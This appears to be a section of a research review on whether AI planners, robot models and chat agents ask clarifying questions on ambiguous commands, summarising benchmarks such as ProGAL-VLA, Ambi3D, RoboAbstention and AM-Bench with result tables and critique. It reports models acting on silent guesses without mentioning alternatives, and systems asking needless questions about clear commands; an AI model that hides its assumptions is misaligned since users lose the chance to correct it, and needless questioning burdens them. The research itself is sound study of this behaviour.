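Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, collected 258 commands for photographs of Iranian homes and offices. Of these, 23 are ambiguous, each with a clarifying question and answer. They also built a planner with a separate step that could ask up to three questions. But none of the 39 commands they used to compare versions of the planner were ambiguous, as they note, so the comparison can't show whether that step asked questions when it should have.

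In *ProGAL-VLA*, Darabi and Trivedi (2026) ran a simulation benchmark with 1,200 clear commands and 1,200 ambiguous ones. They made the ambiguous commands by removing descriptive words until at least two objects matched. For example, in a scene with two red blocks, a blue block and a red apple, "pick up the blue block" and "get the apple" are clear, while "pick up the block" and "get the red one" are ambiguous.

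On an ambiguous command, the robot succeeds only if it asks for clarification before picking anything up, so guessing counts as a failure whichever block it takes. On a clear command, it has to pick up the right object without asking.

ProGAL-VLA, the system they designed for this, is a vision-language-action model with an extra check between the command and the movement:

1. A vision-language model shortens the command to a simple goal, such as "grasp green mug".
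2. An object detector lists the objects in view, along with their positions in three dimensions.
3. The system compares the goal with each object and gives the objects weights that add up to 1.
4. If the weights are spread over several objects, the system requests clarification. Otherwise, it passes the matched object to the part that controls the arm.

The measure of spread is entropy, written

*H* = −Σ *α*ᵢ log *α*ᵢ

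where *α*ᵢ is the weight of object *i*. Take a scene with four objects. If one of them has a weight of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, *H* is about 0.17. If two blocks have 0.49 each and the other two objects have 0.01 each, *H* is about 0.79. A threshold between these values would let the first command through and stop the second.

| System | Asked when ambiguous | Succeeded when clear |
|---|---|---|
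| OpenVLA | 9% | 74% |
| ProGAL-VLA without its object-matching training | 42% | 82% |
| ProGAL-VLA | 81% | 89% |

Because an unnecessary question counts as a failure, ProGAL-VLA can have asked about at most 11% of the clear commands. It separated clear from ambiguous commands much better than most of the text-based planners did, but the robot still acted without asking on 19% of the ambiguous ones.

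The 9% for OpenVLA, an ordinary vision-language-action model, is weaker evidence of its judgment than it seems. Darabi and Trivedi trained ProGAL-VLA partly on their ambiguity benchmark, but they describe the OpenVLA baseline as having no mechanism for handling ambiguity and trained it on a different set of tasks. They don't explain how it came to request clarification. Its uncertainty scores separated ambiguous from clear commands barely better than chance, at 0.52 compared with 0.81 for ProGAL-VLA, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

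The setting is also far simpler than a kitchen. Scenes have three to six objects, mostly blocks, mugs, bottles and fruit, and every ambiguous command leaves out a color, size or similar attribute. As in RoboAbstention, choosing between similar blocks counts as a failure even if no user would care which one the robot took.

ProGAL-VLA also has a rule for guessing when several objects match the goal. According to the paper's supplement, it takes the one the object detector is most confident about. The supplement doesn't explain how this rule fits with the entropy threshold. If the entropy for a command with two matching mugs fell below the threshold, the robot would presumably take the mug that was easier to recognize, perhaps because it was better lit, and would not mention the other.

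### The second system called CLARA

*CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) shares only its name with the 2023 method of Park and colleagues. The earlier CLARA compares repeated answers from a language model to detect whether a command is vague. The new one treats the command as vague from the start and always begins a conversation.

Someone gives the system a photograph of a messy desk and says "tidy the desk up". A chatbot based on Llama 3.2 asks where things should go, for instance whether books belong on the shelf or in a stack on the table. When the chatbot determines that it has enough information, it writes a detailed description, and image-editing software produces a picture of the finished desk. The user can approve the picture or ask for changes, but no robot moves the objects.

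Six people tried CLARA on three scenes and rated from 1 to 5 how well the final picture matched what they wanted. CLARA averaged 2.90. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made a picture without asking clarifying questions, averaged 1.40. Gemini averaged 2.97 when it used the description written by CLARA's chatbot, so nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the questions rather than CLARA's image editing.

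This is evidence that asking helps, at least for commands as open as "tidy the desk up". It doesn't show how often planners ask for help, because Bekris and colleagues instructed the chatbot to ask and ran Gemini in a single step. Even when the chatbot asked questions, the average rating was just below the middle of the scale.

The most useful idea for a household robot may be to show the user a picture of the intended result before moving anything. This is one way for the robot to state its assumptions, and it can reveal a misunderstanding that neither side thought to ask about. If the picture shows the user's mug in the dishwasher, the user can object before the robot touches it.

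### Robot tests of models from late 2026

Recently published papers may test older models. The 2026 CLARA paper appeared in November but reports work from early 2025. *VagueBench*, also from November 2026, tests GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. It removed details from 1,303 household commands and kept a shortened version only if human checkers agreed that it was still unambiguous, so despite its name it doesn't test whether planners ask. With the shortened commands, success fell by about a fifth in relative terms, and the planners returned an empty plan, with no question or explanation, about one and a half times as often.

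Researchers have tested newer models on robots, but mainly to find out whether they can complete tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) ran that model on 12 benchmarks and 8 real robot setups. Its main results are success rates, which came close to 100% on the LIBERO tasks. In one of its two main conditions, the model could take up to ten times the usual number of steps, which gave it more chances to recover from failed actions. Extra steps would help a robot that had dropped a cup, but not one that had put away the wrong cup and treated the task as finished.

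Two other studies from October 2026 have a similar focus. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 operate a robot at a laboratory bench to determine or optimize measured quantities. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on simulated tasks with a definite goal, such as finding a couch and sitting on it.

Google has come closest to testing whether a new robot model asks. In July 2026, it released Gemini Robotics ER 2, the successor to ER 1.6, which abstained on 1.9% of ambiguous referents. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the model requests human help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no rates, and the model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to a separate safety report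 for the results.

No published robot test appears to report how often GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or their contemporaries ask for help with vague household commands. The nearest figure still comes from Chen and colleagues' computer-use tasks, where GPT-6.1 Terra asked about 1 of 28 ambiguous requests.

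## Whether the model registers the ambiguity it does not mention

A planner that takes the blue cup without comment may not have registered the white one as an option, or it may have registered that either cup would fit the command and gone ahead anyway. The user sees the same movement in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case the planner needs better vision or a better grasp of language, and in the second it needs an incentive to mention the ambiguity.

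### Evidence that could tell them apart

Even with people, silence about an ambiguity doesn't show whether they noticed it. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that players in a Minecraft building task rarely asked about ambiguous references and tended to act on an assumption. One builder started acting on the phrase "the same thing" and only later discovered how much work the instruction involved.

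A simple test is to give a model the same commands twice, once to carry out and once with the question of whether they are ambiguous. The test has to include clear commands, as tests of asking do, and the useful figure is a difference:

gap = (share of ambiguous commands called ambiguous) − (share of clear commands called ambiguous)

The gap is about zero for a model that guesses or always gives the same answer, and 100 percentage points for a perfect model.

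Even a large gap does not prove that the model noticed the ambiguity while planning, because the question may prompt it to look for a second reading. Similarly, a person who is asked whether "the cup" could mean more than one thing will probably check the counter again for other cups.

Researchers can avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity while it handles an ordinary request. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize ambiguous questions from the activity of three small chat models. A probe can pick up information the model never uses, so the study also altered the activity of the most informative neurons to test whether the models would switch from answering to abstaining.

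*CLUE* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot commands such as "Pick up the apple". It trains a classifier on a vision-language model's attention maps, which record how strongly the model links each word to each part of the image. If several apples fit the command, the attention should spread across them.

### Questions that models call ambiguous and answer anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compares models' behavior with what they report when asked. It tests question answering and involves no robots, scenes or physical actions. A typical ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

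They drew 1,000 questions from a dataset called AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous and 425 clear, and ran ten models in three settings:

- **Answering.** The model received the question and had to answer it directly.
- **Judging.** The model received a definition of ambiguity and had to label the question ambiguous or unambiguous, explain why and list any interpretations.
- **Behavior.** Another model, GPT-5 nano, read the responses from the answering setting and recorded whether each contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

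The third column below is 100% minus the reported accuracy on clear questions.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
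| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |

The Claude models may be newer than these names suggest, because an appendix table lists Claude 4.5 versions instead.

GPT-4.1 called three quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked about almost none of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity but don't show it. They suggest that training rewards answers human raters find helpful, which does little to encourage a model to express doubt.

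The figures for clear questions weaken that conclusion's claim that the models know when a question is ambiguous. GPT-4.1 called about half of the clear questions ambiguous, 24 points below its rate for the ambiguous ones, and the average gap across the ten models is only 12 points. Qwen2.5-14B called nearly 70% of both kinds ambiguous. That fell to 49% when the ambiguous questions were rewritten to be more specific, so it could partly detect what the originals left out. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and treated nearly every question as clear.

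Su and Cardie also ran the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, and these results are better evidence that recognizing ambiguity and asking about it are separate. The average gap rose from 12 to 21 points, mostly because the models called fewer clear questions ambiguous. But they asked about ambiguous questions less often, with the average rate falling from 1.2% to 0.4%. Most models stopped asking almost entirely, whereas asking should have become more common, or at least more selective, if it depended mainly on recognizing ambiguity.

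Three details of the method affect how to interpret the low rates. The answering setting called for a direct answer, which discourages questions. The behavior labels have no category for stated assumptions, so a response that named the 1982 film before giving the actress would count as an answer. GPT-5 nano's labels are inconsistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, almost none as containing a clarifying question, and none as refusals, yet it labeled only 91.7% as answers alone. Even if every response in that gap contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked one about 8% of the time.

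For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, the results suggest that a model can recognize an ambiguity and still answer without comment. They don't establish that the model recognized the ambiguity while answering, and one appendix result suggests that GPT-4.1 may not have. In a setting named "refuse if ambiguous", it answered 52.0% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 53.2% in the ordinary setting. If the setting included an instruction to refuse ambiguous questions, as its name suggests, GPT-4.1 can't have refused all of the 75.5% that it called ambiguous when judging.

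### Asking models about commands in a room

*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that take visual input recognize when a command is ambiguous. Its benchmark, Ambi3D, has 22,081 commands for 703 scanned indoor scenes, and about 53% of the commands are ambiguous. Three annotators judged each command independently, and the benchmark includes only those on which all three agreed.

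Some of the clear commands look ambiguous at first. "The chair by the window" may be clear in a room with six chairs. The ambiguous commands fall into four types:

- **Instance:** "the cup" when the room has several
- **Attribute:** "the large chair" when several could count as large
- **Spatial:** "to the left of the table", which depends on where the speaker stands
- **Action:** "deal with the cup", which could mean moving it, setting it upright or throwing it out

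The models only had to label each command ambiguous or unambiguous. The table shows how often they were right without any training on the benchmark.

| Model | Instance | Attribute | Spatial | Action | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | 14% | 15% | 12% | 12% | 89% |
| Chat-Scene | 19% | 12% | 17% | 20% | 81% |
| Video-3D LLM | 13% | 36% | 7% | 2% | 90% |
| LSceneLLM | 9% | 11% | 6% | 9% | 93% |
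| Robin3D | 7% | 10% | 5% | 8% | 94% |
| LLaVA-3D | 60% | 96% | 63% | 91% | 54% |
| LLaVA-Video | 90% | 97% | 88% | 92% | 21% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3% | 6% | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| InternVL-3.5 | 21% | 39% | 11% | 12% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL | 28% | 67% | 49% | 23% | 78% |
| AmbiVer | 54% | 88% | 78% | 59% | 68% |

Ding and colleagues designed AmbiVer for the task. Six of the other ten systems had an overall accuracy below 52.5%, which a program could reach by labeling every command ambiguous. LLaVA-Video scored 90% on instance ambiguity, but it also called 79% of the clear commands ambiguous.

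The instance column is the most relevant to "put the cup away", and its gaps are small. Chat-Scene called 19% of the ambiguous commands in this category ambiguous, and also 19% of the clear ones. The largest gap among the ten ready-made models was InternVL-3.5's, at 15 points. Several models did much better on attributes. LLaVA-3D's gap was 50 points for attributes but 14 for instances, and Qwen3-VL's was 45 for attributes but 6 for instances. A word like "larger" hints at a problem before the model looks at the room, as "favorite" does in RoboAbstention.

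These models' silent guesses probably come in large part from failing to register the ambiguity. AmbiVer's results suggest that vision is part of the reason. AmbiVer uses an object detector to find candidates in about 100 video frames, merges views of the same object, and gives Qwen3-VL up to six candidates with a map of the room. With this input, Qwen3-VL recognized 54% of instance ambiguities, compared with 28% when it worked from eight video frames. A second cup, for example, may not have appeared in those eight frames. False alarms also rose, from 22% to 32% of clear commands, but the gap between recognition and false alarms widened from 6 to 21 points.

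Training on 19,950 labeled commands helped much more, raising the ten models' accuracy to between 77% and 83% on new rooms. Small models can therefore learn the task, but some of the gain may come from recognizing differences in writing style. A language model wrote many of the ambiguous commands from templates, while human experts wrote the deceptively clear ones.

Ding and colleagues tested versions of the video models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their results can't explain why GPT-5.4 acted on all 420 of RoboAbstention's ambiguous referents. Ding and colleagues also didn't ask the models to carry out the commands, so the study measures whether the models recognize ambiguity but not how they act on it.

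### The planner that could name the potato

In one REI-Bench example, the planner mistakenly took a plate instead of a potato. When a person prompted the same model to reflect on the phrase "the heated one", it named the potato. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models can interpret such phrases but don't fully use this ability while planning.

This is a single example without a success rate. It also shows a planner missing the only sensible reading of a command, which is different from registering two equally good readings and leaving one unmentioned.

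A larger experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports the same idea. They added a step in which the model works out what the user is referring to and rewrites the command before planning. With LLaMA3.1-8B and the complete conversation, the share of tasks with a missed target fell by 10 percentage points, to 28.5%, when the instruction was vague, and by 14 points, to 40.1%, when the conversation was vague too.

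Part of this gain probably comes from removing distractions. When the instruction already named the object, the extra step still cut missed targets by about 6 points, roughly as much as leaving out the conversation did. In the vaguest condition, the model still missed the target in four out of ten tasks, so planning interfered with only some of the correct interpretations.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the plan

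A planner's confidence score might reveal an ambiguity that is not apparent from its actions, but a single score does not separate different kinds of uncertainty. A robot may be unsure whether it can grip a wet cup or unsure which cup the user wants, and only the second uncertainty calls for a question. KnowNo's option scores and confidence levels that the model states in words both have this weakness.

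Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the doubts separately. Their method, CURE, feeds the command, the scene and the finished plan into a small Llama model and uses its internal activity as input to further small networks. One network estimates how unclear the command is, *A*, from 0 to 1, and how likely the plan is to succeed, *p*. Another pair of networks measures how unfamiliar the task is, *F*. The combined uncertainty is

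*U* = 1 − (1 − 0.6*A*)*p* + 30*F*

Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of success and the task is completely familiar, so *F* is zero. *U* is then 0.10 if the command is clear and 0.64 if it is fully ambiguous, even though the robot is just as capable of carrying out the plan. Yin and colleagues train the success estimate only on clear commands, so that wrong guesses about vague commands don't lower it.

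Instead of estimating clarity, a slower version asks a language model directly whether the command gives enough information to identify the object and the location. Yin and colleagues tested how well each signal ranked tasks by whether they would succeed. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Signal | Kitchen | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.22 | 0.33 |
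| Probability of KnowNo's top option | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Direct question about ambiguity | 0.43 | not tested |
| CURE | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| CURE with the direct question | 0.47 | not tested |

In the kitchen, the model's answer to one yes-or-no question about the command predicted success better than its stated confidence in its plan, and nearly as well as CURE. A language model could evidently detect problems with a command that its confidence in the plan didn't fully reflect. On a second measure, which tracks how success improves as the robot asks for more help, the yes-or-no question scored 0.37, slightly worse than KnowNo's 0.40.

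These figures measure how well a signal predicts success, which is only loosely related to whether the robot needed to ask. A lucky guess counts as a success, and a clear command can fail because of a bad plan. CURE's internal measurements are also weak evidence about the kitchen planner, because they came from a smaller model that read the plans after Llama-3.3-70B had written them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their networks need training for each set of tasks.

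### Making the model rate the request

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, directly tested the need to ask for clarification. One part of the study used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. Matsnev removed either the object or the destination from about half of the tasks, leaving goals such as "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked for clarification on one of these tasks received the full goal.

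The simplest agent chose an action and then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. The new version first rated its doubt about the request from 0 to 1, then chose an action and rated its confidence in that action. A doubt rating of 0 meant the goal was fully specified, 0.5 meant the user probably had an unstated preference, and 1 meant critical details were missing. If the doubt rating was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask for clarification.

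Matsnev points out that an agent with only one confidence rating has to either report low confidence, as it would for a difficult task, or choose one interpretation and report high confidence. With two ratings, it could record 0.8 for doubt about which mug the user wants and 0.95 for confidence that it can fetch the mug it picked.

Matsnev reports precision, recall and accuracy, which together give the rate of asking for each kind of task:

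| Model | One rating: asked when underspecified | One rating: asked when clear | Two ratings: asked when underspecified | Two ratings: asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26% | 15% | 48% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 90% | 39% | 93% | 66% |
| GLM-4.7 | 5% | 0% | 61% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30% | 14% | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 17% | 73% | 30% |

The percentages are consistent with roughly 50 to 95 tasks per run instead of the planned 100, so differences of a few points mean little.

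The average gap between underspecified and clear tasks rose from 17 to 36 points. GPT-OSS-120B changed most. With one rating, it hardly distinguished between the two, even though it was prompted to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. With a separate rating for the request, its gap was 43 points. For this model, GPT-5.1 and GLM-4.7, the results favor the view that the planner could recognize missing information but didn't act on it until it had to assess the request. DeepSeek was an exception. It asked about clear tasks more often, and its gap shrank.

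The instructions for the second rating, however, told the agent to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option. This advice may explain some of the improvement, since it could have led the models to notice gaps they would otherwise have missed.

The tasks also used words like "something" and "somewhere", which make the missing detail obvious in a way that "the cup" does not. GPT-5.1 still didn't ask for clarification on half of the underspecified tasks, although a user who says "somewhere" might accept any shelf. In Matsnev's online shopping tasks, where the missing details were colors and other product options, the same agent asked for clarification on 11% of underspecified requests and 26% of clear ones.

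The ratings mean different things for different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of underspecified household tasks, while DeepSeek asked about 98% and made fewer unnecessary requests. A threshold that suits one planner could therefore stop another from asking for clarification.

Doubt about the request predicted task failure poorly, and confidence in the action usually predicted it better. This is reasonable, because an agent that notices a missing detail and asks about it receives the full goal and may then succeed. But confidence in the action was too high. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate in all five of Matsnev's sets of tasks.

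### From chat to robots

The chat results apply best to planners that receive the scene as text. If the prompt lists a white cup and a blue cup, the model has access to both candidates, much as it can recall several versions of *Annie*. Matsnev's household tasks provide the closest evidence for such planners, and they similarly show that a model can recognize missing information without asking about it.

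Planners that work from images can miss an ambiguity because they never detect the second cup. Small models often seem to fail this way in Ambi3D. Larger models may detect more. In RoboAbstention, GPT-5.4 mentioned the block "on the right", which suggests that it had detected another one.

Models that turn images directly into movement can hold information that barely affects what they do. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) changed the instruction while keeping the scene the same, and found that information about the target remained accessible inside the models but the words of the instruction contributed little to the movement. Those tests concerned following an instruction, so they don't show that such a model registers when an instruction could refer to either of two cups, but they do suggest that a signal for ambiguity found inside a robot's network might not influence the arm.

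Researchers could test this directly in robot planners by reusing RoboAbstention's photographs. They could ask GPT-5.4 how many objects fit "the bowl", include some photographs with only one bowl, and compare its counts with its responses when told to pick up the bowl. If it counted two bowls but had chosen one without comment, failure to detect the second bowl would be an unlikely explanation.

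## How prompts and a built-in option to ask change the rate

Rewording a prompt had the largest effect in these studies. Yeke and colleagues took 1,000 commands from RoboAbstention, their benchmark of commands that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, and told two planners that they could abstain. With the same photographs and commands, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview's abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%.

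### Rules, examples and both together

Yeke and colleagues compared three new prompts with their standard one.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Rules | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Rules and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The standard prompt instructs the planner to respond with what it would do to complete the task. The prompt with rules limits that instruction to tasks that are clear, feasible and supported by the image. It describes abstaining as "a valid and expected robot behavior" and lists eight situations that call for it, including a command that could refer to several objects. It also instructs a planner that abstains to give its reason and, where appropriate, ask for clarification.

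The prompt with examples contains nine short cases. Eight call for abstaining, one for each category in the benchmark. The ambiguous case has two similar bottles, and the sample reply is to ask which one to move. The ninth case has a single blue sponge by the sink, and the robot picks it up. This prompt also includes the sentence that permits abstaining, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the examples alone.

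The eight situations in the rules match the benchmark's eight categories almost one for one, so the planners had something close to a description of the test. Some examples also resemble test items. One includes the phrase "my favorite snack", and a sample command from the benchmark has "my favorite drink". Developers could reasonably put such rules in a household robot's prompt, but the planner would probably do worse on problems the rules don't cover.

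### The effect on "the bowl"

The new prompts raised abstention rates in every category, though less evenly for GPT-5.4 Mini than for Gemini. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's rates ranged from 0% to 33% across categories, and the rules raised most of them to between 50% and 97%. Gemini's rates ranged from 0% to 61% with the standard prompt and were usually between 84% and 100% with the new ones. With rules and examples together, both models abstained on every command that depended on a personal preference.

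These results also imply a minimum rate for Gemini on ambiguous referents such as "the bowl". With the combined prompt, its average over the eight categories was about 95%, so even if the other seven rates were all 100%, the rate for ambiguous referents would be about 60%, or 56% allowing for rounding. In the full benchmark, with the standard prompt, it was 1.9%.

GPT-5.4 Mini averaged about 83% across the categories, below its overall rate of 88.6%. If the 1,000 commands had the same mix as the full benchmark, the model must have done worse on the smaller categories, which include ambiguous referents. The 83% average is too low to set a useful minimum for any one category.

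### No clear commands to compare with

These results don't show that the planners learned to tell vague commands from clear ones. As in the rest of RoboAbstention, the right response to every command was to abstain, and the only clear task was the sponge example in the prompt.

Suppose 10 out of every 100 commands in a home are vague, and two robots each ask about 9 of them. The first also asks about 5% of the clear commands, so it asks 13 or 14 questions in total. The second also asks about half of the clear commands, so it asks 54. Most people would probably stop using the second robot, but both would score 90% on a test like this one.

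Earlier work suggests that prompts may make models treat clear commands as ambiguous. When prompted to label their own answers "certain" or "uncertain", text-based planners flagged nearly every task as uncertain, though only a little over half were ambiguous. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) similarly report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted chat models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information.

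The main test of CIGAsk, a training method, uses questions about financial tables. Of these questions, 16% are ambiguous, often because the user hasn't said which year they mean. A simulated user answers any question the model asks. The first three rows below show Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with different prompts. The last row shows the same model after CIGAsk training. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, and 1 is perfect.

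| Approach | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Fixed template: ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Model chooses whether to ask | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

The template in the second row forced the model to ask about every question, so that row doesn't show how often the model would choose to ask. In the third row, the model could choose, and it asked about clear questions more often than ambiguous ones. Out of every 100 questions, it would have asked about roughly 40, only 5 of them ambiguous.

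A newer model can do better with a prompt alone. In Matsnev's household tasks, GPT-5.1 rarely asked about clear goals when prompted to rate its doubt about the request. Yeke and colleagues' planners are newer still, so they may also rarely ask about clear commands, but only a test that includes such commands could show this.

CIGAsk trains the model with two rewards. The first adds 0.3 points when the model asks for clarification of an ambiguous question, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. The second depends on how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the right answer, so a useful clarifying question earns more than a vague one. When Li and colleagues removed the first reward, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous questions. Even with both rewards, about six in ten of its clarifying questions would have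 been unnecessary, because clear questions were much more common than ambiguous ones.

### Four prompts for working out what "it" means

Asking is unnecessary when the earlier conversation already identifies the object. Jiang and colleagues tested four ways to help a planner make that connection:

- a warning that the command may be vague
- examples of how to interpret vague references
- an instruction to reason about the references step by step before planning
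- a separate step that rewrites the command before the planner sees it

These are the results for LLaMA3.1-8B when it had the complete conversation.

| Method | Missed target: vague instruction | Missed target: conversation vague too | All failures: vague instruction | All failures: conversation vague too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% | 77.9% |
| Warning | 31.3% | 49.9% | 71.0% | 77.3% |
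| Examples | 32.7% | 49.9% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.9% | 47.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Rewriting first | 28.5% | 40.1% | 66.4% | 70.7% |

All four methods reduced missed targets, but only rewriting clearly reduced failures overall. With a vague instruction and no help, 51% of the runs that found the right object still failed. With a warning or examples, 58% did. Jiang and colleagues argue that long prompts make it harder for small models to understand language while planning. The extra targets the planners found may also have belonged to harder tasks.

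Rewriting probably worked best because it separated interpreting the command from planning, so the model planned from a short, explicit command. With step-by-step reasoning, the model also had to interpret the command first, but in the same response as the plan and with the whole conversation still in the prompt.

The warning also lowered success in some tests where the command already named the object. Jiang and colleagues suspect that it made the planner treat clear instructions as vague. A similar warning in a household robot's prompt could make the robot ask needless questions.

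None of the four methods lets the planner ask the user anything, so even a better interpretation is still a silent guess. But the robot could easily state the rewritten command before moving, for example by saying "I'll put the potato in the sink", which would give the user a chance to object.

### Making the planner look things up

The software around a model can also change how often it asks. *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes SG-CoT, a system that has the planner search for information before it decides. A vision-language model turns the camera image into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and relations such as "inside" or "above". The planner starts with the names of the objects and the kinds of attributes and relations it can search for. It then queries the graph until it is ready to act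 or ask.

In one example, the user wants the robot to move the block from the red bowl to the green one. The planner searches for red bowls and finds two. It looks up their contents, finds a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other, and asks which block the user means.

Rana and colleagues ran 400 trials on a simulated table. In a quarter of the trials, the table held a duplicate of the target object. In another quarter, the target was missing, and in another, the command replaced the target's name with a vague word such as "something". The remaining quarter were clear. The team compared SG-CoT with three other systems that could also ask questions, including the 2023 version of CLARA. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

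| System | Asked: duplicate object | Asked: missing object | Asked: vague word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, with asking added | 26% | 48% | 79% |
| CLARA | 48% | 37% | 70% |
| Inner Monologue | 70% | 81% | 95% |
| SG-CoT | 77% | 96% | 99% |

When there were duplicate objects, the same model asked for clarification in 26% to 77% of trials, depending on the system around it. The ProgPrompt result suggests that adding "ask" to the list of possible actions isn't enough by itself.

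More information about the scene isn't enough to make the planner ask either. When Rana and colleagues gave the planner the whole scene graph at once, it asked about 32% of duplicates, compared with 52% when it did a single search. The graph contained both objects in every version, so searching seems to have made the planner compare them. Searching takes more computing, averaging 4.2 model calls per trial, compared with 1 for ProgPrompt and 2.2 for Inner Monologue.

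Duplicates were still the hardest case for SG-CoT. Rana and colleagues explain that a search for a missing block returns nothing, which makes the problem obvious, but either of two red blocks satisfies the request. The planner can pick one and finish the task. If the blocks were exact copies, as the method of duplicating the target suggests, many users wouldn't mind which one it picked.

Asking also helped less often than the table implies. SG-CoT succeeded in 51% of the trials with duplicates, compared with 62% for Inner Monologue, so at least 26% of these trials included a question but still failed. When the planner asked, it had to label the type of ambiguity, and a wrong label ended the trial, though a real user might have answered the question anyway.

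The experiment included clear commands, but the results don't list them separately. SG-CoT's rates for the three kinds of ambiguity average 91%, while its overall accuracy is 80%. If the overall figure gives clear commands the same weight as each kind of ambiguity, SG-CoT handled only about 48% of the clear trials correctly, perhaps because its high rate of asking included many unnecessary questions. However, the same calculation with success rates gives 77%, and the two figures are hard to reconcile under the scoring rules.

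### Checking the command before planning

*CIRRA* describes a household system that checks a new command before planning. A language model checks whether each action matches exactly one of the robot's skills and whether the location is clear. If either check fails, the system must ask the user a question and offer a few likely interpretations, and it may not fill in the missing detail itself. The planner then receives the completed command.

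As described, the check covers actions and locations but not objects. If three cups stood on the same counter, "pick up the cup" would name one skill and one location, so it could pass even if the user wanted a particular cup.

The benchmark for this system has 120 situations in which a new command arrives while the robot is busy. The robot has to combine the new task with its current one, save it for later, interrupt what it is doing or ask a question. Asking is the right response in 21 cases, including "Put my cup away too". Nine of the 21 come from a rule that vague destinations never identify a room. Under this rule, if someone says the kitchen recycling "goes out too", the robot should ask where to take it, which many people would find tiresome.

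Running on Qwen3-8B, the system made the right decision in 74.2% of cases. Most of its 31 errors were unnecessary questions, so it asked needlessly in at least 16 of the 99 cases that didn't need a question. But in the waste-handling category, where 10 of the 20 commands needed a question, it got 19 right, so it missed at most one needed question.

A simpler version, in which the language model only chose one of the four responses, was right in 59.2% of cases. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the simpler version was right in 87.5% of cases and the full system in 91.6%, so the extra structure mattered much less. The ambiguity check's contribution is unknown because these figures cover all four responses and no test removed only that check.

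### The same models in different software

Agents that work on computers also ask at different rates depending on their harness, the software that assembles the model's prompt and carries out its requests to use tools. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or a restriction was ambiguous or missing.

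Across the six incomplete versions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in an average of 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The rate varied more across harnesses (standard deviation 7.4 percentage points) than across models (3.9 points), so the choice of harness seemed to matter more than the choice of model.

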